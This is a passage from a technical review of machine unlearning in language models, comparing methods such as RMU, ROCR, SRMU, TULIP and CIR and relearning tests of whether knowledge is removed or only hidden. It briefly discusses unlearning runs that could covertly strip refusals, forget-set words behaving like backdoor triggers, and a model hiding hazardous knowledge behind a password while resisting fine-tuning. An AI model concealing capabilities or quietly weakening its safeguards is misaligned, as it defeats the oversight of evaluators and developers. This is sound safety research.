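All four combinations produced about the same amount of forgetting. Truthfulness improved clearly only when the vector was meaningful, and it improved more when that vector was a displacement. The displacement may also have been longer, since the paper gives a coefficient of 6.5 for RMU and 14 for the truth displacement on Zephyr-7B. These results roughly support Li and colleagues' claim that direction doesn't matter for forgetting, but they also show that it matters a good deal for the model's other behavior.

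Refusal is the most obvious concept to use, because it could replace RMU's gibberish with a clear reply. ReVa, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces RMU's random vector with a refusal vector to make the unlearned model more honest. The test in *Unlearners Can Lie* suggested that this swap can make a model decline most questions on the forgotten subject. Because Llama-3-8B has refused harmless instructions, an evaluator should also check whether the model still answers permitted questions before calling such a result an improvement.

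Dang and colleagues see the side effects as both useful and risky. A developer who has to unlearn something anyway could make the model more truthful in the same training run. Adding the truth vector at run time also raised truthfulness, but it didn't selectively remove hazardous knowledge. But someone could also use a training run presented as unlearning to weaken a model's refusals. They recommend that developers document and review the target concept along with the forget and retain sets. They caution that their results don't show that arbitrary concepts can be controlled this way.

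The evidence that the choice of target can remove refusals seems stronger than the evidence that it can improve truthfulness. The improvements are modest and come from models of 7 billion parameters, whereas Llama-3-8B lost almost all of its refusals. The gains in truthfulness also depend on the layer, and at layer 30 of Zephyr-7B the truth vector did no better than a random one.

### Turning one person into another

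*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses a different person as the target. Its method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), can make a model treat the novelist Stephen King as Donald Trump.

The method averages the representations at the end of each name over a few sentences, which gives $h_f$ for the person to forget and $h_t$ for the replacement. If $v_f$ is the MLP block's usual output for King, the new output is

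$$v_r=v_f+(h_t-h_f)$$

Replacing $v_f$ with $v_r$ turns $h_f$ into exactly $h_t$. ROCR then changes the down-projection with the same kind of null-space edit that UniErase uses. ROCR calculates the new output directly, without gradient descent, so one redirection takes about 21 seconds.

On Llama 3 8B, ROCR lowered the average probability of the right answer to direct questions about 200 real people from 46.1% to 13.1%, while NPO lowered it to 24.5%. With ROCR, the probability for multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.5% to 54.0%, so a lot of the knowledge remained accessible in that format. Scores on the retained knowledge fell by at most 8% of their original values.

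Ye and colleagues compared six replacements for King. Well-known people worked slightly better than obscure ones, and the video game Minecraft and avocado worked slightly worse than people. The researchers suggest that a model's richer knowledge of a famous person overrides the original more strongly.

The model's answers about Stephen King take on attributes of the target. With Trump as the target, the model said King's first novel was *The Art of the Deal* and his family settled in Queens. With Tim Cook, it referred to a "Stephen Cook" who runs Apple and has never published a novel. With Minecraft, it said King's family settled in Sweden, the game's home country.

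Two variants of ROCR test whether the target has to be a real concept. ROCR-noise uses a random vector of the same length as the original representation, and ROCR-reject uses a vector trained to produce refusals. Both worked well. ROCR-noise produced slightly less forgetting than the others. ROCR-reject sometimes produced more than standard ROCR, but its results varied more between question formats. Standard ROCR was the most stable and disturbed the retained knowledge least.

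So the choice of target again has only a modest effect on forgetting but changes the reply a lot. Ye and colleagues praise the redirected answers for sounding natural, but these answers carry the same risks as the fluent, made-up answers seen with NPO. When the information to be forgotten is about real people, the refusal variant seems better, even if it is less consistent.

### When an ordinary question contains a forbidden word

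Unlearning can also affect a harmless question that happens to contain a word from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* tests this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biosecurity papers. A model should find the question no harder, and the original Zephyr-7B in fact did slightly better. The unlearned models did much worse:

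| Method | MMLU | MMLU with the added term | The same, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| Random displacement | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

(NPO and DPO each appear with whichever of two retain losses did worse.)

The paper compares this to a *backdoor attack*, in which someone trains a model on tampered examples so that a particular trigger makes it misbehave. In RMU, the forget-set words become triggers by accident. The forget term trains the model to map them to $cu$, and the retain set contains little that would train it to make an exception when the rest of the text is harmless. Later layers then use the displaced vector when computing the answer to an unrelated question.

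On this account, a longer target should do more damage. Accuracy on the altered questions did fall as RMU's $c$ or Adaptive RMU's $\beta$ rose, so the paper recommends unlearning at early layers, where a shorter target is enough. But models trained with NPO and DPO, which have no target vector, lost even more accuracy. Accuracy on these questions averaged 33.8% over six output-based variants, compared with 46.5% for the three methods that redirect representations. The problem seems to come from unlearning in general, and a long target makes it worse.

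The proposed fix, Random Noise Augmentation, adds fresh noise $\delta$ to the frozen model's representation of each retain-set text. The noise has mean zero and variance $\nu$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, such as those caused by a stray forget-set word. The fix raised the two averages to 48.6% and 55.1%. For RMU, it also did better than weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, which scored 49.7% and 49.4% on the altered questions.

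The theory behind the fix is less convincing. It gives the probability that the fix cancels a trigger's effect as approximately

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g'\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the trigger, and $g'$ and $g$ are the gradients of the loss with and without the trigger. The probability is at most one half, and it is about 35% when the two variances are equal and the two gradients have equal length.

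The theory also assumes that training leaves noise in the model's own representations. But in RMU, the noise affects only the retain term's target, and averaging over it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big\lVert h-(h^{\text{frozen}}+\delta)\big\rVert^2=\lVert h-h^{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2+d\nu$$

The extra term is a constant, so the noise doesn't change RMU's average training objective and only makes individual updates noisier. This may still help, perhaps by stopping the model from fitting the forget set too closely. The fix also weakened forgetting slightly, with WMDP accuracy rising from 28.2% to 29.8% for RMU and from 28.6% to 30.0% for Adaptive RMU. A shorter target might therefore provide part of the benefit. Models with the fix also relearned the forgotten material faster.

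### Choosing which coordinates to move

RMU sets a target for every coordinate without regard to what that coordinate does. Chen and colleagues try to concentrate on those that matter for the forget set. Their method, Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU), gives coordinate $i$ an importance of

$$I_i=\log\Big(1+\frac{f_i}{r_i+\epsilon}\Big)$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are its average activations on the forget and retain sets and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. After dividing by the largest importance, SRMU multiplies each value by a random sign and a coefficient $c$ to get the target.

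Suppose the forget-set averages are $(4,1)$ and the retain-set averages are $(1,4)$. The importances are $\log 5$ and $\log 1.25$, or 1 and 0.14 after scaling. With signs $(+,-)$ and $c=10$, the target is $(10,-1.4)$. The first coordinate gets a large target because it is much more active on the forget set than on the retain set.

Weighting the target by importance still changes the unimportant coordinates. A coordinate with importance near zero gets a target near zero, so training erases its value on forget-set text. To preserve it, the target would have to include the frozen model's value, as LUNAR's does.

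SRMU nevertheless helped when the retain set came from the same field as the forget set, the situation in which RMU does badly. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

SRMU lowered biosecurity scores by 10 points more than RMU did, with similar damage to the rest of the model, but the scores are still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

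Chen and colleagues credit both the importance map and the random signs, but their tests with Wikipedia as the retain set support only the map. When they replaced the signs with numbers drawn from 0 to 1, as in RMU, average WMDP accuracy changed from 27.2% to 27.6% and MMLU from 57.1% to 56.7%. Without the map, MMLU fell to 51.7%. Giving every coordinate a plus sign reduced MMLU to 28.8%, which is odd because RMU's random vectors are only about 30 degrees from that direction. A vector of ones is about 1.7 times as long as a typical vector with entries drawn from 0 to 1, so its length may have caused the drop.

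### Knowledge and toxicity need different targets

All these methods were built to remove knowledge, but developers may also want to remove a behavior, such as writing abusive text. Atil and colleagues argue that the two tasks need different training objectives, because models store facts and produce toxic language through different mechanisms.

For hazardous knowledge, they keep RMU's random direction but measure angles instead of distances. The forget term becomes $1-\cos(h,u)$ and the retain term $1-\cos(h,h^{\text{frozen}})$, so the target's length no longer matters. They also adjust the weight $\alpha$ during training. The method beat RMU by 0.03 to 0.07 on their combined score for forgetting and retention on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.00, which indicates that MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance.

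A similar objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues then trained probes to find a toxicity direction $w_i$ at each of nine layers and minimised

$$\sum_i (h_i\cdot w_i)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the representation of a toxic text's last token at layer $i$. The minimum is zero, when no representation has any component along its layer's toxicity direction. Unlike the ablation with large coefficients, this loss gives the model no reason to overshoot. It needs several layers because the direction changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine below 0.5, and changing one layer at a time had little effect.

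This objective reduced toxicity by 6–24%. The combined score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. RMU left the score unchanged or slightly lowered it. RMU's random target is evidently a poor way to remove toxicity. The type of behaviour being removed may not explain the difference, though, because the toxicity method also changes more layers and uses a direction learned from examples. Applying the multi-layer objective to hazardous knowledge would help separate these explanations.

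## Where the knowledge is: choosing which weights to change

RMU trains the MLP weights in three layers, UniErase edits five down-projections and LUNAR edits only one. Editing weights can change a model's answer even if those weights don't store the relevant fact, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. So when researchers say they have located a fact, they may mean either that they found the weights that store it, which seem the natural ones to change in unlearning, or that they found weights they can edit to change the answer.

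Suppose that, after the name "Carmen Montenegro", the MLP block in layer 5 adds $(0,3)$ to the stream, and later layers turn a large second coordinate into the answer "Historical". An edit that makes layer 9 add $(0,-3)$ after the same name stops the model from giving that answer. The edit leaves the weights in layer 5 unchanged, and anyone who reverses it gets the answer back.

### Do MLP blocks store facts?

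The case for editing down-projections starts from the key-value reading of the MLP block. On this reading, the block's output is a weighted sum

$$m=\sum_i c_i v_i$$

where the *value* $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$. The coefficient $c_i$ depends on how well the input matches the $i$-th *key*, a vector in the up-projection.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers picked 160 keys at random and retrieved the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text that ends in a range of times. The researchers then used the output embeddings to find each value's top-scoring token. In layers 1 to 10, this token almost never matched the word that came next in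 the key's top example. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low.

These results are good evidence that keys detect patterns, but weaker evidence that values store facts. The experiments examined next-word prediction, not facts about people or places. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 key-value pairs. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's total output was not the top token for any of its individual values. If a fact depends on hundreds of values, each of which also contributes to other facts, an editor can't remove it by deleting a single entry.

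### Causal tracing and its critics

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to find the layers that matter for a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but replaces the vector at one token and layer with the one from the clean run. The tracing effect is the probability that this restores:

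$$p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noisy name, restored vector})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noisy name})$$

In practice, the researcher restores several neighbouring layers together. On average, the effects were largest in early to middle MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit the down-projection there. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

A large tracing effect shows that information about the answer passes through a point in the network, but earlier layers may have supplied that information, so the weights at that point don't necessarily store the answer.

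Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing at least predicts where editing works. They used ROME to replace 652 facts in GPT-J with false ones at each of nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

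ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Most of the variation that the choice of layer explains probably comes from poor results at the last layer. But the high success rates are still evidence that an edit doesn't have to happen where the fact is stored, because ROME could overwrite a fact at almost any layer tested.

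Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing was most informative in a task designed to imitate it, but even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose one.

### How the unlearning methods choose

RMU selects a layer by benchmark scores, LUNAR by the quality of the refusals, and UniErase by following fact-editing practice. None of these procedures measures where the model stores the forget set.

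The methods also edit different layers. LUNAR selected layer 16 in Llama 3 8B, while UniErase edited layers 4 to 8 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and both largely stopped their models from answering questions about TOFU authors. Either the facts are spread across both sets of layers, or at least one method works without editing the layers that store them.

### Unlearning when the storage site is known

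Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared targeted edits with random ones. They used three existing methods to find the values most relevant to a tenth of the TOFU authors. For each method, they applied NPO to only the top 10% of values. As a control, they applied NPO to only a random 10%. The random choice gave the best balance of forgetting and retention on both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

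This could mean that the three methods are bad at finding facts, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew which values held the facts. They first fine-tuned a model on the retained authors. They then taught it the remaining authors while allowing only a random 10% of the values to change, so that everything the model learned about those authors was in that 10%. Finally, they tried to make the model unlearn those authors by changing either the same values or a different random 10%.

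Their main score is the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, and higher is better. To measure forgetting, they check how much of a true answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. They trace the curve by blending the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: storage site | Llama 3.1 8B: other site | OLMo 2 7B: storage site | OLMo 2 7B: other site |
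|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the storage site made no detectable difference, with every p-value above 0.3. This is surprising because restoring the old values at that site would bring back the reference model exactly. Training evidently doesn't reach that solution. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the MLP outputs in every layer to match those of the reference model. Even with this much more direct objective, changing the other site worked about as well as changing the storage site.

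The experiment doesn't settle the matter for RMU. Lee and colleagues left out the retain term, which RMU needs to separate the forget set from other text, and set the target at layer 21 instead of an early layer. The experiment also compares only weak forgetting at different sites, because none of the methods forgot well by TOFU's standard. When model utility had fallen by 5%, the logarithm of forget quality was still between about −8.6 and −14.3, while a forget quality of 0.05 has a base-10 logarithm of −1.3.

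Lee and colleagues also drew both sets of values at random from the whole model, so each set spanned all the layers. Their result suggests that it matters little which values within the layers an unlearning method changes, but it can't show whether the choice of layers matters. Training on ordinary text can change all of a model's weights, so the facts it learns may be arranged differently from facts confined to a random tenth of the values.

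### Random masks in image classifiers

A similar comparison comes from image classifiers. SalUn, a popular unlearning method, updates only the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared this saliency mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping everything else in training the same.

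In all three cases, the classifier stopped assigning images to the forgotten class. The researchers then averaged the internal features of five images from that class and tested whether other images of the class lay closest to this average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this recovered 93.2% of the images after SalUn, 93.9% with a random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a retrained model. So the choice of weights made little difference, and all three classifiers still grouped the forgotten images together.

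Habbati and colleagues trace this to the gradient. Before they applied any mask, about 92% of the gradient's squared length lay in the later part of the network, so every mask left the largest updates there. The saliency masks also weren't specific to a class, since a mask for one class overlapped with masks for other classes about as much as with a mask computed from the retained images.

In a further test, they froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. A linear probe scored 96.8% at identifying the class, close to its 98.0% after SalUn. But the probe also scored 91.8% on a retrained model, so a high probe score is only weak evidence that a classifier retains knowledge of a class.

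These results apply only partly to language models. Habbati and colleagues tested one small convolutional network and no transformers, and the network had to forget a whole category rather than a fact about one person. Their explanation also doesn't apply to RMU, which computes its loss at layer 7 and sends no gradient to later layers. The need for a random control still applies. If developers claim that their method finds the right weights, they should show that changing an equal number of randomly chosen weights works less well.

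### Choosing directions instead of weights

If each weight contributes to many concepts, ranking weights by importance may not separate those that matter for the forget set from those that matter for the retain set. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, therefore choose directions in a layer's output instead. Their method, ReGLU, builds on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices.

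ReGLU starts the correction in directions where forget-set outputs are large and retain-set outputs are small. With $C_F$ and $C_R$ as the averages of $hh^\top$ over the two sets, these are the top eigenvectors of

$$(1-\beta)\,C_F-\beta\,C_R$$

Suppose a layer's output has two uncorrelated coordinates whose average squares are $(4,1)$ on the forget set and $(1,4)$ on the retain set. With $\beta=0.5$, the matrix has $1.5$ and $-1.5$ on its diagonal, so the correction starts along the first coordinate.

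During training, ReGLU also penalises $\lVert B^\top P\rVert^2$, where the columns of $P$ are the main directions of the retain-set outputs. This protects retained text less than UniErase's null-space projection does, because the projection acts on the inputs and the penalty acts on the outputs. Under ReGLU, a retained input can still produce a different output if the change lies in a direction that retain-set outputs rarely use.

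Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU on Zephyr-7B with a loss that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They considered only models that kept at least 95% of their MMLU accuracy. Average WMDP accuracy was 47.7% with plain LoRA, 38.1% with the best method based on weight importance and 35.1% with ReGLU. The new starting directions alone lowered it to 39.9%, and the penalty alone to 40.4%. Plain LoRA normally starts from random directions, so the drop from 47.7% to 39.9% is some evidence that the choice of directions helps.

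However, Xiao and colleagues compared ReGLU only with other LoRA methods. ReGLU lowered biosecurity accuracy to 41.8%. In Chen and colleagues' reproduction on the same model, RMU lowered it to 28.8% and kept about 97% of the model's MMLU accuracy. ReGLU's better choice of directions evidently didn't make up for its weaker objective.

Wen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Lock on Target! Precision Unlearning via Directional Control*, also work with directions. Their method, DOGE, takes the difference between the mean activations on the forget and retain sets at each layer and scales it to length 1, giving a vector $u$. During training, it doubles the part of each activation along $u$ for forget-set text. For retain-set text, it removes that part in a random half of the cases:

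$$h\leftarrow(I+uu^\top)h\quad\text{(forget)},\qquad h\leftarrow(I-uu^\top)h\quad\text{(retain)}$$

This is meant to tie the forgetting to $u$ and make retained knowledge independent of it.

The results don't support the claim of precision. DOGE and RMU scored nearly the same on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (24.9% and 25.2%) and on MMLU (61.6% and 61.3%). On TOFU, Wen and colleagues say that DOGE had the lowest ROUGE score on the forgotten authors, but their table lists 50.5 for DOGE and 44.9 for RMU. DOGE's score on the retained authors was 52.9, the lowest of any method, so the model lost almost as much knowledge of them as of the forgotten authors.

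### Sensitive attention heads

All the methods described so far concentrate on MLP blocks or whole layers. An attention block has several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. Tian and Zhou use these heads in their method, ALMPU, presented in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*.

To find the sensitive heads, they freeze the model and multiply each head's output by $1+A$, where $A$ is a trainable vector. They train these vectors to make the model better at predicting hazardous text, with a penalty that keeps most entries near zero, and select the heads with the longest vectors. In Zephyr-7B, many of the selected heads were in layers 5 to 9, close to RMU's usual layer. But a long vector shows only that adjusting the head helps the model predict hazardous text. A head that helps with all scientific writing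 could have an equally long vector, because the procedure doesn't compare hazardous text with harmless text.

ALMPU then alternates between an ordinary RMU update and a simulated attack on the selected heads. The attack adds small vectors to the heads' outputs and trains the vectors to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. The next RMU update has to work despite these vectors. Tian and Zhou don't assume that unlearning has to change only the selected heads.

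The aim is to make forgetting survive later fine-tuning. Tian and Zhou measure forgetting as 100% minus accuracy on biosecurity questions, so random guessing would score about 75%. RMU started at 70.9% and ALMPU at 70.1%. After fine-tuning on ten samples of the forget set, RMU dropped to 51.6% and ALMPU to 66.7%. After 50 samples, they were at 36.1% and 42.2%, close to the original model's 35.4%.

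Tian and Zhou also varied which heads received the added vectors:

| Heads | Before fine-tuning | After 25 samples | After 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 70.1 | 53.4 | 42.2 |
| Random 25% | 69.2 | 45.1 | 38.2 |
| Random 75% | 64.3 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| All heads | 63.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |

Using all the heads protected the model slightly better against fine-tuning than using the selected ones. The selection mainly helped the model forget more initially. It did beat the random choices, unlike the methods in Lee and colleagues' test. But after fine-tuning on 25 or 50 samples, it beat a random 75% of the heads by less than two points.

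### A different layer for each question

RMU and LUNAR use one layer for the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues argue that the best layer depends on the question. Their evidence comes from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one that had learned all the TOFU authors and one that had learned all but 5% of them. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the missing authors. When they replaced its vector at the last position with the first model's vector from the same layer, accuracy rose to 100%.

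Complete success is unsurprising at the end of the network, where the transplanted vector goes almost straight to the unembedding matrix. How early the transplant starts to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues recorded the first layer at which it worked and kept working at every later layer, and this boundary varied widely between tokens. They describe the layers before the boundary as forming the answer and those after it as reading the answer out. A model that never learned the facts can also read the answer out, so they argue that unlearning should not change the later layers.

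Finding this boundary requires a retrained model, so their method, TULIP, estimates it with the *logit lens*, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer. Suppose that "Historical" is the top token at layer 18, "Romance" at layer 19 and "Historical" again from layer 21 onwards. The estimated boundary is then layer 21. At that layer, TULIP minimises

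$$\cos^2\big(\phi(h),\,w_t\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the final normalisation and $w_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer token. At the minimum, the vector no longer points towards the answer at all. Only the layers up to the boundary receive updates from this term, while a retain term keeps representations of other text close to the original at every layer.

The table gives forget quality on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B. Higher forget quality means a closer match to the retrained model. Utility here is an average ROUGE score on material the model should still know.

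| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% | Utility after forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

When asked for the name of a geology author from Karachi, the RMU model still correctly answered "Hina Ameen". The TULIP model answered "Anaya Jehangir", the same wrong name that the retrained model gave. LUNAR's refusals lower its score on this measure. With 10% of the authors to forget, though, LUNAR had higher forget quality than TULIP on Llama 3.2 3B (0.37 against 0.16), but lower utility. On WMDP, TULIP reduced biosecurity accuracy to 37.0% and RMU only to 45.2%, but RMU has done far better in other studies of the same model.

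TULIP differs from RMU in both its layers and its loss, so Kim and colleagues also varied the layers alone. Using one fixed layer for every token did worse than TULIP, whichever layer was used. Moving every estimated boundary earlier or later by the same amount also did worse. Giving RMU the per-input layers raised its forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39, with almost no change in utility. With the same layers, TULIP's loss reached a forget quality of nearly 1.00. These comparisons come from single runs, but they suggest that the layer and the loss both contribute.

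This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because their two sites covered the same layers. Depth seems to matter a lot, but there is little evidence that the choice of weights within those layers does. Depth can matter for reasons unrelated to storage, such as whether later layers can rebuild the answer. TULIP's boundary marks where the answer becomes readable at the end of the prompt, and the weights that supplied it may be many layers earlier. TULIP's updates can reach those weights, but its loss would be just as low if a layer near the boundary learned to cancel their contribution.

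## Removed or hidden: what relearning tests show

A model can stop giving an answer because its weights no longer contain the information, or because one layer now cancels what another still supplies. Benchmark scores are the same in both cases, but the difference appears when someone changes the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would happen if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine another world in which it dates from 1949, and suppose that a developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date. If the unlearning removes the date, the two models differ only through the randomness of training, and nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the trained weights and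 $U$ as the unlearning method, this means

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much the weights reveal about the answer. If $I$ is above zero but the model doesn't give the answer, the method has only concealed it. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess, because general knowledge already rules out the year 1200.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a model with billions of weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies whether unlearning removes or hides knowledge in a two-layer network, where researchers can inspect that knowledge directly. For large models, they need an indirect test.

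### Unlearn everything, then teach most of it back

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set doesn't clearly show whether the knowledge was removed or hidden. Li and colleagues restored an RMU model's cybersecurity scores this way, but the model might have learned the material again. Deeb and Roger's *relearning test* avoids this problem by randomly splitting the forgotten facts into a set $T$ (80%) and a set $V$ (20%). The developer unlearns both sets, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on $T$ alone, and the score is the model's accuracy on $V$. The facts must be independent, so that learning those in $T$ gives practically no help with those in $V$.

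Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. Three contained knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events (the Years set), MMLU questions grouped into unrelated fields, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The fourth contained random birthdays for invented people, which the model first learned by fine-tuning. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for relearning and scoring.

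The tests covered RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, each unlearned model had lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after relearning, divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On the Years set, RMU's forget accuracy stayed high after relearning even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%.

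The recovery rate counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the rate is 89%, but with chance at 25%, the unlearned model has regained only 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 82%. A model that had lost all the knowledge and could only guess would still have a rate of 36%. The correction is too small to change the conclusion.

Roger (2024) concludes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that current unlearning is much closer to refusal training than to removing information. In an adversarial study, Łucki and colleagues (2024) also found that hazardous knowledge can be recovered after RMU.

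### What recovery can and can't prove

After relearning, the model knows answers that were not in $T$. If $T$ gave no clue to them, they must have come from the weights, so the unlearning hadn't removed them. This argument depends on $T$ and $V$ being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for the invented birthdays by taking a model that had never learned any of them and fine-tuning it on $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ never rose above 31.2%. There is no equally clean control for real events, because pretraining covers so many of them. Still, some overlap between facts is unlikely to explain recovery rates near 90%.

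*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers another explanation of what fine-tuning does. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the fact itself or by damaging the model's concept of a capital. By the paper's measure, the update that unlearns this fact also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Relearning other facts would then repair the shared concept and make the untouched fact usable again.

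On this account, the fact is still in the weights, but the model isn't actively suppressing anything. The account matters more for designing new methods, since it implies that unlearning should leave shared concepts unchanged.

A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning on $T$ might not uncover $V$ if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger built a difficult case by teaching the birthdays only to the first half of the layers and then unlearning them only in the second half. The first half didn't change during unlearning, so it still contained the birthdays. Relearning raised accuracy on the forget set from 35% after unlearning to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that a method hides by editing layers other than those that store it.

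Roger notes that a model could pass the test with its hazardous knowledge intact if it output that knowledge only when given a password and also resisted fine-tuning. Roger considers it hopeless to make a model strongly resist fine-tuning by someone with full access to its weights, so the test is usable for now.

On the invented birthdays, unlike on the other sets, recovery rates for the two output-based methods were below 35%, close to what a model with no knowledge would get, but they remained high for RMU. An earlier version of the data hid this difference because it gave some names two birthdays. Facts learned by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, though one dataset is weak evidence. TOFU and PISTOL both rely on fine-tuned facts, so success on them may exaggerate how well LUNAR and UniErase would remove pretraining knowledge.

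The relearning results also weaken the evidence from Li and colleagues' linear probes, which found little hazardous knowledge in RMU models. If RMU moves the activations for all hazardous text to nearly the same point, a probe that reads those activations can't tell them apart, even though the weights still hold the information needed to make them distinct again.

### Collapsing what the facts have in common

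Sondej and Yang's method, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR), tries to keep unlearning away from shared concepts. The update to a weight matrix is a sum over tokens,

$$\Delta W\propto\sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. Activations for different facts are very similar, so an update for one fact also changes the output for others. CIR removes the common part of $a_t$ and $g_t$ before multiplying them.

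CIR finds the common part by computing the mean activation over the forget set and the *principal components*, the directions in which the activations vary most around that mean. It removes the mean direction and the top 24 components from the activations, and does the same for the gradients with 36 components.

Suppose the activation is $(10,1,0)$ for the fact about France and $(10,0,1)$ for the fact about Spain. An update proportional to the first vector changes the output for France by $10^2+1^2=101$ units and the output for Spain by $100$. If CIR removes the shared first coordinate, the update is proportional to $(0,1,0)$, which changes the output for France by 1 and the output for Spain by 0. Each step now has a much smaller effect, but it affects only the intended fact.

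CIR works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang pair it with *MLP breaking*, which penalises an MLP output $m$ for pointing in the same direction as the frozen model's output:

$$\frac{\max(0,\;m\cdot m^{\text{frozen}})}{\text{average of }\lVert m^{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2}$$

The loss reaches zero once the two outputs are perpendicular. RMU's loss, by comparison, keeps pulling until the representation arrives at one particular point.

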